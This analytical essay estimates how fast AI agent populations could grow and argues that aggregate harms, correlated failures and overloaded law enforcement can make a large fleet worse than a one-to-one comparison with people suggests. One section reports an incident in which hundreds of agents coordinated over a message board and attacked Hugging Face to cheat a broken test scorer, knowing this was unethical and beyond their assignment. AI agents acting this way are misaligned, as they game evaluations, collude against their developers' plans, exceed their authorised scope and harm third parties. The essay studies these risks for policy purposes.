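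### More chips

Deployers can increase the number of worker-equivalents by running more chips, getting more work out of each chip, or buying more chips with what the agents earn. The supply of chips is the easiest of these to measure. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales have grown more slowly since the rush of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

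These figures count only arithmetic, but agents also depend on a chip's memory and how quickly it can move data. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* therefore builds an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. On this index, the capacity of all the chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the test load, in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of stored text and adds about 1,000 new ones. A GB300 can handle eight times as many of these requests as Nvidia's older H200.

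Li expects growth to slow. The next generation of Nvidia's chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, so another eightfold jump is unlikely. The index is also a calculation of what the hardware could do. When Epoch AI ran the model Kimi K3 on GB300 chips, it got about half the predicted throughput.

### Cheaper work

Each chip also does more useful work as models become more efficient. In September 2026, Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains, they found the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token, so a model with a low price per token gained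 no advantage if it used many tokens. OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 a question to reach a certain score on doctoral-level science questions in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

A 13-fold fall in price probably doesn't mean that the same chips can run 13 times as many workers. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* mentions one possible explanation for the fall, that the first company to sell a new ability charges a premium until competitors arrive. When that premium disappears, customers pay less but the chips do no more work. The fall also slows with time, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% two years later. At the slower rate, prices fall less than fivefold a year.

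Better chips account for only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, or roughly a 1.5-fold improvement a year. The rest must come from smaller or better-trained models, better software for running them, and lower profit margins, though nobody has settled how much each contributes.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar trend, with the price of a given benchmark score falling five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. But it also reports that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from using models that cost more to run. A customer who always buys the best model may save little, because the best model keeps changing. Emberson and Roodman concede that their own figure assumes customers always switch to the cheapest model able to do the task, but most don't. A model with a good test score can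 also fail to finish a real piece of work and have to start again, which makes it cost more per completed job than its price per question suggests.

The two trends apply to different populations of agents. The best models may stay expensive, which limits how many of them anyone runs. But a *human-level* agent has to match an ordinary working adult, and that standard is fixed. Once a model meets it, later models can meet it with less computation, so the number of human-level agents could grow at the faster rate even while the best models remain scarce.

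### Earnings and research

Earnings could speed up both of these trends. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it, and that the same work would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. A deployer who can sell the work for close to the human price can use the difference to buy or rent more chips, then sell the work those chips do. Karnofsky expected this reinvestment to turn several hundred million copies into billions.

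Companies are already spending on this scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion of capital spending by the largest data-centre companies in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But Li and Bye describe much of the industry's spending as a bet on work that agents will do later. If the bet fails, growth funded this way could stop suddenly. Growth could also slow as agents multiply, because a larger supply of debugging lowers its hourly price.

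Agents could also do research that lets the same chips run more agents, as discussed in Karnofsky's interview with Wiblin. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much each round of research improves efficiency. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers leads to improvements that let the same chips run three times as many. The next round then starts with more researchers and makes faster progress. If doubling them instead reduces the computing each one needs by only a fifth, each round adds less than the one before, and the loop fades unless somebody buys more chips.

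Amodei believes the loop has started at Anthropic, where AI writes much of the code, and that one generation of AI may be only a year or two from building the next by itself. Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, doubts that having more AI researchers would be enough to speed up progress very much. Even millions of them would have to divide up a problem, coordinate their work and combine the results, and nobody knows how well a group of that size could do it.

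### How long until a billion?

The number of years it takes to reach a billion worker-equivalents is log(1 billion ÷ starting number) ÷ log(yearly growth factor). The next table uses the median and both ends of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, counting from late 2025.

| Growth per year | Years from 400,000 | Years from 7 million | Years from 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 11.3 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
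| 3.3-fold (total chip capacity) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 5-fold | 4.9 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 13-fold (price of fixed performance) | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the whole fall in price becomes extra work, which is unlikely by itself. But the drivers multiply, so if the number of chips grew 2.5-fold in a year and the computation needed for each job halved, the total would grow fivefold. The starting estimate matters as much as the growth rate, and it is uncertain by a factor of several hundred. That estimate also covers only one company, so the world as a whole would reach a billion sooner.

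An AI workforce growing fivefold a year would go from 200 million to 1 billion in the last year before it reached a billion, adding 800 million workers while the human population grew by about 69 million. Even if the workforce only doubled each year, it would add 500 million in that last year. Economists sometimes add AI agents, counted in worker-equivalents, to the human population and call the total the effective population. A billion AI workers would raise it by only about 12%. On average, institutions would notice the speed of the change before its size, though this might not hold if deployers concentrated the new workers in a few places.

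### Electricity

Hardware can't grow exponentially forever, and electricity supply is an obvious candidate for what limits it. Seven million AI workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers per chip. At that rate, a billion workers would need about 69 million H100-equivalents. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, they would draw about 96 gigawatts in total and use about 840 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That is almost nine tenths of the roughly 945 TWh that the International Energy Agency projected in 2025 for all the world's data centres in 2030.

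That is a lot of power but not an impossible amount, and the true figure may be lower. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips drew a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt than the H100. At 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a billion workers would draw about 46 gigawatts and use about 400 TWh a year. For comparison, all AI data centres together draw 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario.

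The electricity that AI workers would need depends more on how many workers each chip supports than on how much power each chip draws. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, each of OpenAI's inference chips supported fewer than one worker, and a billion workers would need roughly half the electricity the world now generates. At the high end, each chip supported about 600 workers, and a billion would need about 2 gigawatts, the power of two large nuclear reactors. Electricity could therefore limit growth severely or hardly at all, depending on how many tokens a day's work takes.

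On the median figures, chips would not be a firm limit for long. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at 3.3-fold annual growth it would have 66 million a year later. Not all of them will run agents, but the supply seems likely to be large enough within a few years unless chip production or data-centre construction slows.

### Memory, buildings and customers

Memory is the most likely cause of such a delay. Each running agent needs fast memory to store a record of what it has read and done, and the record grows as the agent works. An AI chip's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached directly to it, therefore limits how many agents the chip can run, even when it has processing power to spare.

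Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. A new memory factory costs $15 to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, which cites forecasts that shortages could last through at least 2027. Analysts cited in TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* estimate that supply will meet only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is one of the main memory manufacturers, expects the shortage to last until 2030.

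Li and Bye already account for the memory limit in their range of 33 to 171 million agents. A shortage here means that customers want more memory than factories make, and growth can still be fast. Manufacturers are giving AI data centres priority over phones and personal computers, so the supply for AI can grow faster than total memory supply as long as there is memory left to divert from other uses.

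Deployers also need data centres to house and power the chips. Epoch AI describes today's largest AI data centres as approaching 1 gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. A billion AI workers would draw 96 gigawatts and fill about a hundred data centres of that size, each needing land, a building, and either a grid connection or its own power station. Li and Bye caution that construction could delay when the chips they count start working. Such a delay would postpone growth by months or years without lowering the eventual total by much.

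Customers might want fewer agents than the chips could run. Agents still fall short of what many employers need. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. People may also hesitate to give an agent the passwords and payment cards it needs to act for them. According to Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks*, Goldman Sachs considers this kind of trust a condition of growth.

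Even so, Goldman Sachs estimates that the number of tokens people and companies use each month could rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to about 120 quadrillion. That is 2.2-fold growth a year, near the top row of the table. If models wrote one in nine of those tokens and read the rest, they would write about 440 trillion a day, enough for 55 to 550 million worker-equivalents at the rates from METR's tasks. This demand forecast therefore suggests a large workforce in 2030, but probably still below a billion.

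For the moment, however, demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI expects demand for long agent sessions to raise the price of the best models, and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Higher prices limit the number of agents for a while by discouraging low-value uses, but they also encourage manufacturers to build more factories. There's no reason to expect any of these physical limits to stop growth at a level institutions can manage.

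### Caps on computation

Governments could deliberately limit growth by capping the computation used to train and run AI models, as Aguirre proposes. Developers would have to measure and report this computation. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, he thinks governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and through security features inside the chips, like those in modern phones. In a worked example, he sets the caps at 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it.

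The training cap limits how capable each copy can be, but it doesn't limit the number of copies. It could even increase that number, because a developer who keeps to the cap may build a smaller model that needs less computation to run.

Whether the cap on running would limit numbers depends on what counts as one system. If every copy is a separate system, the cap has no effect on the total. By Epoch AI's guesses, a copy of GPT-5 writing 35 tokens a second needs 3.5 to 21 trillion FLOP per second, which is millions of times below the limit of 10^20. The cap is much stricter if all of a company's copies count as one system. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the limit equals about 50,000 H100s, or about 750,000 worker-equivalents at 15 per chip. OpenAI's fleet would have been far over this limit in 2025. But another company could then run another 750,000, and a large developer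 would have a strong reason to split itself up or license its model to others. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents could run 400 such systems, or 300 million worker-equivalents in total.

A limit on speed would do even less to restrict the total work agents do. Suppose a deployer has enough chips to run a thousand copies at ten times human speed, and a new law holds every copy to human speed. The deployer can run ten thousand copies on the same chips instead, and may get slightly more work out of them, because chips generally serve many slow copies more efficiently than a few fast ones. The law would therefore increase the number of agents, though it would still help anyone who has to supervise or interrupt a single agent.

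To limit the total, a government would have to cap the computation available to all agents together, for example by giving each country or company a quota of chips for inference. Aguirre's accounting would supply the measurements, though he designed his caps for another purpose. A quota of 10 million H100-equivalents would hold the workforce to about 150 million at today's rate of 15 workers per chip. If the computation needed for each job then fell threefold a year, the same chips would support over 1.3 billion workers two years later. To hold the number steady, regulators would have to keep cutting the quota, taking working chips away from companies that had broken no rule. They would still miss any copies running on chips outside the accounts, including copies of models that anyone can download.

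## If each agent is no worse than a person, can the total still be worse?

Hardware limits and caps on computation may not keep the number of agents down, so the per-agent comparison has to work for very large populations. Suppose a year of AI labour involves exactly as many crimes, mistakes and accidents as a year of an ordinary adult's work. The total could still be worse than we would expect from looking at one agent. Harms add up, a very rare act becomes likely once enough agents have the chance to commit it, a shared safeguard can run out of capacity, and copies of one model can all fail at the same time.

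### Harms add up

In an invented country, 100 million people work, and they commit one serious violation for every 10,000 years of work. That makes 10,000 violations a year. Employers then add a billion AI worker-equivalents with exactly the same rate:

violations per year = number of workers × violations per worker-year

The country now has 1.1 billion workers and 110,000 violations a year. That is eleven times as many violations as before, even though each agent is no worse than a person.

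A copy that runs around the clock at human speed does as much work as three employees, so anyone who compares it with one employee will expect only a third of the violations it commits.

One reply is that the country also gets eleven times as much work done. Passengers judge an airline by its accidents per flight rather than by its total. A country of 100 million has more murders than a country of 1 million, but few people would conclude that the larger country should have had fewer people. If agents committed half as many violations as people for the same work, giving them a person's tasks would make those tasks safer.

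Harm per unit of useful work is probably the right measure for most everyday mistakes, because the gains can be used to compensate for the damage. It is less convincing when some people gain, others are harmed, and nobody compensates those who are harmed. The value of the work may also fall as agents multiply. The first million might debug hospital software, while the last million summarise unnecessary meetings. The last million would commit as many violations per hour of work as the first, but more per dollar of benefit.

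Deployers can respond by shutting down agents that aren't worth their cost, but they count only the costs they pay themselves. Suppose an agent earns its deployer $20 a day after paying for chips, and does an average of $30 of damage a day to strangers. The deployer will keep it running, and will start a thousand more if they earn as much. If a court makes the deployer pay for the damage, each agent loses $10 a day and the deployer has a good reason to shut it down. Deployers' decisions therefore protect other people only as far as the law makes deployers liable.

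### Rare acts become likely

Some acts are so harmful that one is too many. If each of N agents independently has a probability q of committing such an act in a year, then:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-billion chance, q, of committing a certain act in a given year. The chance of at least one such act that year is about 0.1% with a million agents and 63% with a billion. A billion agents would commit one such act a year on average, but none in some years and two or three in others.

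This is less alarming than it sounds if the agents really resemble people. If each of the world's 8.3 billion people had the same one-in-a-billion chance, about eight such acts would happen every year, and a billion agents would add one more. Humanity has already survived whatever ordinary people do once in a billion years of life.

There is no such record for agents, and testing can't easily replace one. If testers run a model n times and never see the act, they can be 95% confident only that the act's probability is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without the act. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model can give safe answers throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

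The same researchers offer a partial solution. For each request, they estimate the probability, however small, that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, so they can forecast what a much larger set of requests will produce. Their forecasts worked for sets up to about a thousand times larger than those they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. A developer who tested a million requests could therefore forecast the results of about a billion. Anthropic's own agents made at least that many decisions in a month.

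### A shared limit runs out

An invented town has a water plant that can neutralise 100 litres of solvent a day, and each of its workshops spills one litre a day. With 80 workshops, the tap water is clean. With 200, 100 litres a day get through, and with 400, 300 litres do:

solvent in the tap water = spills − capacity of the plant (or zero, if the plant can cope)

Doubling the number of workshops from 200 to 400 triples the pollution, even though none of the 400 is dirtier than the original 80. The damage from one more litre depends on how many other workshops are spilling. Police and public offices can also handle only a limited number of cases and visitors.

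Harm per unit of work rises here too, from nothing at 80 workshops to three quarters of a litre per workshop at 400, so it is not enough to point out that benefits also add up. However, 400 workshops can afford a bigger plant than 80 can. If the plant grows in step with the spills, the water stays clean, just as a fraud office that grew with its town would keep up with its cases.

### Copies fail together

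Copies of the same trained model share its flaws, so many can fail at once. This correlated failure doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes them cluster in time.

Suppose a deployer runs a million copies, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, 1,000 fail per day. The variance, which measures how far the daily number strays from that average, is:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

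N is the number of copies, p is the chance that each one fails, and r is the correlation between two copies' failures. The correlation is 0 if the copies fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The terms before the bracket give the variance for independent copies. The bracket adds a contribution from every pair of copies, and a million copies make about 500 billion pairs, so even a small correlation has a large effect on the variance.

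The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. At r = 0 it is about 32, so nearly every day has between 900 and 1,100 failures. At r = 0.01 it is about 3,160, more than three times the average. Because the number of failures can't fall below zero, a standard deviation that large means there must be many days with few failures and a few days with very many. For example, there might be no failures on ten days out of eleven and 11,000 on the eleventh.

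A repair team that can handle 1,500 failures a day would always keep up with the independent copies. With the correlated ones, it would sit idle for ten days and then fall far behind, even though the average is well within its capacity. A larger fleet doesn't solve this, because at r = 0.01 the spread stays at about three times the average however many copies there are. With independent copies, the spread shrinks relative to the average as the fleet grows, which is why insurers like to have many customers.

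Correlation between agents' errors can reduce failures as well as increase them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the example of two judgements that are each right 80% of the time. If the job fails when either judgement is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared errors. If it fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared errors. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that at least one of a billion agents will commit some rare act, but more likely that many will commit it together. It is most harmful where people rely on one agent to catch another's mistakes.

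### How often models fail together

Independent researchers Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured r directly in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of agents, with the first agent handing its work to the second, and a program scored the results by fixed rules. In a third of the tasks, both agents ran the same small model from the company Mistral. One agent failed on 39% of these tasks and the other on 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. The correlation was 0.92.

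Some of that could come from the first agent passing bad work to the second. But when the researchers kept the agents from seeing each other's output, both agents in a same-model pair still failed in 83% of the cases where either did, compared with 90% in the handoff. Replacing one agent with a different model lowered the correlation to between 0.75 and 0.82. Choosing that model from a different company made no reliable further difference.

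A correlation of 0.92 is far too high for a whole fleet, because these agents were always working on the same task, while a million copies in real offices would mostly be doing different things. But if one pair of copies in a hundred is working on the same task and the other pairs fail independently, the average correlation is still about 0.009, almost the value that produced the 11,000 failures in one day.

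Beaumaster and Schrater tested stronger models using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. The models read the opening of 250 games and inferred which of two hint conventions each player was using. The researchers then checked how often three copies of a model all misjudged the same player. They also reanalysed data on people, including volunteers in a forecasting tournament. The table shows some of their results beside the Mistral result.

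| Who failed | How often all failed together | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents running the same Mistral model | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 16% | 3.4% |
| Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 9% | 0.15% |
| Three human forecasters from the most accurate tenth | 2.95% | 0.15% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made about a third as many individual errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but its three copies still failed together more than half as often as GPT-5.4-mini's did. All three copies shared most of Opus's mistakes. By the researchers' measure, the three copies were equivalent to only 1.11 independent observers.

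The last two rows come closest to the comparison a government needs, which is whether copies make the same mistakes as one another more often than people do. The forecasters were individually about as accurate as Opus 5.5, but three forecasters were all wrong a third as often as three copies. This is only weak evidence that copies are worse, because the forecasters were predicting world events and Opus 5.5 was reading a card game, which is a very different task. Forecasters who could see their team-mates' predictions were more likely to be wrong together than those on different teams, but forecasters who had only received the same training were not.

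Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. Models may agree partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

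*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is.

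Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the chance that all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 5.2% of the mathematics problems were missed by all 67 models, about twice the share that their pairwise correlations predicted. That was only 17 problems, though, and the effect disappeared on a multiple-choice science test.

### Many firms, one algorithm

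A shared model can make the total worse even when nothing goes visibly wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, who ranks the candidates imperfectly, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

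If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. When each firm uses its own evaluator instead, the second evaluator may find a good candidate whom the first underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by adopting it, whatever its rival does, yet when both adopt it, they make worse hires on average than if both had kept their own evaluators. This happens only when the algorithm's advantage over the evaluators is modest, because a nearly perfect ranking would lead both firms to the best candidates.

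The result contradicts the intuition behind comparing agents one by one. A test of one algorithm against one evaluator would correctly favour the algorithm, but replacing every evaluator with the algorithm would still be a mistake.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those without interviews were presumably unsuitable. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic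 Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of many agents misbehaving together happened in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and a group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

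About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A mistake in the test had made many of the tasks impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

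The attack involved 58% of the agents on the message board, but no more than a few per cent of all the agents launched, most of which never found the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Participation had been about 20% until one agent reported a breakthrough.

Such a rapid change would have been almost impossible if these agents had been deciding independently. But shared flaws aren't the only possible explanation. The agents were also persuading one another and assigning one another work, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in collaboration. Nobody ran the same test with 1,200 different models or 1,200 people, so we can't tell from this incident how much of the agreement came from using one model and how much came from the agents talking to one another.

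This incident shows that hundreds of copies can make the same bad decision within about half a day, and that a developer's plan to keep agents separate can fail. A single incident can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The test involved hacking, impossible tasks and an unusually persistent model, and OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against cyber misuse.

A group of 700 correlated agents also provides less evidence than 700 independent ones would. The variance formula implies that N correlated agents carry as much information as N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × r] independent ones. If r were 0.5, the 533 agents would carry about as much information as two independent ones. The same applies to good behaviour, so a million copies working safely for a month are much weaker evidence of safety than a million different people doing so.

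The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In a personal post, Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used in his forecast, went further than the joint report. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

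### One correction reaches every copy

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. That one decision dealt with the source of about 95% of the agents involved, including copies that had done nothing wrong but might have in the same situation. No human institution can do anything like this. Convicting one fraudster, for example, does not reform everyone else with the same weakness.

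The advantage could be very large. In the earlier example, a billion agents commit 100,000 violations a year, or about 270 a day. If a single flaw in their shared model causes all of them, and the developer notices the pattern and corrects the model after ten days, the violations will stop at about 2,700. A billion people with the same initial rate would go on committing 100,000 a year. The similarity that makes copies fail together also makes them easier to fix, so a high r can be an advantage when failures are small, visible and spread over time.

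Correction helps much less when damage happens quickly. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent reported its breakthrough early on 11 July, and by that afternoon the attack had spread to most of the agents on the board. Early the next day, many of them stopped running at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The correction also has to remove the cause. OpenAI had already discovered in early July that agents were misusing the internal system through which they exchanged messages. It replaced the system on 6 July, which erased the messages, and allowed the tests to restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages through the new system. The replacement had removed one opportunity without changing the model's behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent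 root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to check whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot correct every copy, because anyone can keep running the old version even after the developer finds a flaw in it. A bad update would also spread as quickly as a good one, so a cautious developer would test a correction on a small share of its agents first, and the rest would keep the flaw during the test.

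### When the per-agent comparison is enough

Comparing one agent with one person would be enough if all of the following were true:

1. For the same amount of work, an agent causes no more harm than a person, including very rare and serious harm, and someone has run enough tests to know this.
2. The benefits of additional agents outweigh the additional harm, and the people who suffer it receive compensation.
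3. Shared safeguards grow at least as fast as the demands that agents place on them.
4. Copies fail together no more often than people do, or developers correct shared flaws before they do much damage.

These conditions are easy to believe for a few thousand bookkeeping agents that work separately and whose mistakes an accountant can reverse. The fourth condition has less evidence behind it for a large fleet running one model, especially if the copies can communicate or are supposed to check one another's work. Whether the third holds depends on the institution and on how quickly the agents arrive. An unchanged model could therefore satisfy every condition in January and fail two of them by December because its deployers had started more copies.

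## Can law enforcement keep pace with the number of agents?

Most societies rely on police, regulators and courts to limit lawbreaking. These bodies have a limited enforcement capacity, meaning they can investigate and penalize only so many violations in a given time. If AI agents increase violations faster than governments add capacity, each violator becomes less likely to face a penalty.

### The chance of a sanction

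Police mostly deter violations through the threat of a later penalty and rarely stop them in progress. The standard model of deterrence comes from a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. He assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. As a first approximation, the gain has to exceed the expected sanction, which is the probability of a sanction times its size.

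Becker approximates the output of police and courts by the number of offences that end in conviction, which equals the number of offences times the probability of conviction. If an authority can carry out C investigations a year and there are V violations, it follows that:

probability of a sanction ≤ C ÷ V

The ratio of investigations to violations is an upper limit on the chance of a sanction, because some investigations fail. Suppose an authority can carry out 10,000 investigations and faces 20,000 violations. A violator has at most a 50% chance of a sanction, so a $10,000 fine creates an expected loss of at most $5,000. If violations rise to 200,000, the maximum chance drops to 5% and the maximum expected loss to $500. The fine would have to grow tenfold, to $100,000, to deter people as strongly as before.

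Many violators couldn't pay $100,000, and harsher penalties have other drawbacks. Becker himself notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (University of Michigan Population Studies Center, 2015) summarises Michael Mueller-Smith's finding that long prison sentences often turn prisoners into career criminals, which raises crime. An authority short of investigators therefore can't count on harsher penalties to make up for the shortage.

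### How overload feeds itself

Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, describes two classrooms. In a quiet one, the teacher can give her attention to the one child who throws a spitball, so the others learn that nobody gets away with it. In an unruly one, she is busy breaking up a fight, so the children learn that they can get away with almost anything. Both classrooms could have the same children and the same teacher, because order and disorder are each self-sustaining.

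The same thing can happen with the numbers above. Suppose 200,000 businesses each have one chance a year to break a rule that carries a $10,000 fine. For 20,000 of them, the gain exceeds the fine, so they always break it. The other 180,000 would gain $1,000 each. As long as only the 20,000 break the rule, the expected fine is $5,000 and the rest obey the rule. But if all 200,000 break it, the expected fine is $500, and none of the 180,000 has a financial reason to stop.

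Breaking the rules becomes profitable above 100,000 violations, the point at which the chance of a sanction is 10% and the expected fine equals the $1,000 gain. A temporary surge past that point, perhaps from a wave of badly configured agents, would give honest businesses a reason to break the rules too, and they would continue after someone had fixed the agents. To reverse this by adding staff, the authority would need to carry out more than 20,000 investigations a year, although 10,000 had been plenty before the surge.

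Economists have often modelled this kind of overload, for example in Joel Schrag and Suzanne Scotchmer's *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Crime* (1994). Baker and Miceli (2024) show how a high crime rate can overwhelm enforcers with a limited budget and so sustain itself. In *Preventing Crime Waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2010) find that low-crime and high-crime outcomes arise naturally when an authority has to set its resources in advance and can't adjust them afterwards. Most police forces are close to that position because they receive a budget once a year, while a deployer can start a thousand agents in an afternoon. Bond and Hagerty also find that extra enforcement resources may make crime worse.

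AI agents weaken the usual assumption in these models that no single offender can affect the probability of punishment. In Tabarrok (1997), this probability falls as total crime rises, but each criminal takes it as given. A deployer with 180,000 agents could commit enough violations by itself to lower the chance of a sanction from 50% to 5%, and might do so deliberately to hide the few violations it cared about. To do the same, a human criminal would have to recruit 180,000 accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan.

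### Evidence from people

Some human markets already have the low conviction rates that overloaded police would produce. *The policy construction of illegal markets* reports that the United States convicts barely 1,000 people a year for money laundering, although surely many tens of thousands launder significant sums. If there are 50,000 of them, about 2% are convicted each year. This doesn't prove that police are overloaded. The article suggests that enforcement in illegal markets may be weak because governments are balancing conflicting interests. If a government doesn't much want convictions, there will be few of them whatever the crime rate.

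Some evidence also suggests that people respond when a threat becomes more believable. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* cites research by Blais and Bacher in which a written reminder of the penalties for insurance fraud influenced what policyholders did. The tipping models depend on this kind of response, but the research doesn't show a whole population moving from one stable state to the other.

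The same article recommends Kleiman's strategy of dynamic concentration. An authority with few staff warns a group of potential violators, then responds quickly and heavily to the first who ignore the warning. Suppose the authority in the example picks 50,000 of the 200,000 businesses and announces that it will direct all 10,000 investigations at them. Even if they all break the rule, each faces a 20% chance of a sanction and an expected fine of $2,000, so the 45,000 that stood to gain only $1,000 stop. The authority can then keep a few hundred investigations for that group and move the rest to the next group, which in principle could restore order without hiring anyone.

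A regulator could also use this strategy on deployers, one industry at a time. It would need to know who the deployers are and which of their agents had broken the rule, but using agents makes both harder to determine.

### Penalties reach the deployer

A court can't usefully fine or imprison one copy of an AI model, because the copy owns nothing and deleting it leaves every other copy running. Legal penalties therefore work through the people and companies behind the agent, who decide how carefully to supervise it.

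Suppose a deployer's thousand agents commit ten accidental violations a year, each carrying a $10,000 fine, and a monitoring system that costs $20,000 a year would prevent nine of them. If each violation has a 50% chance of being sanctioned, the system saves $45,000 a year in expected fines, so the deployer buys it. If the chance is 5%, the system saves only $4,500, so the deployer doesn't. Overloaded enforcement therefore gives deployers less reason to prevent accidental violations, as well as less reason to avoid deliberate ones.

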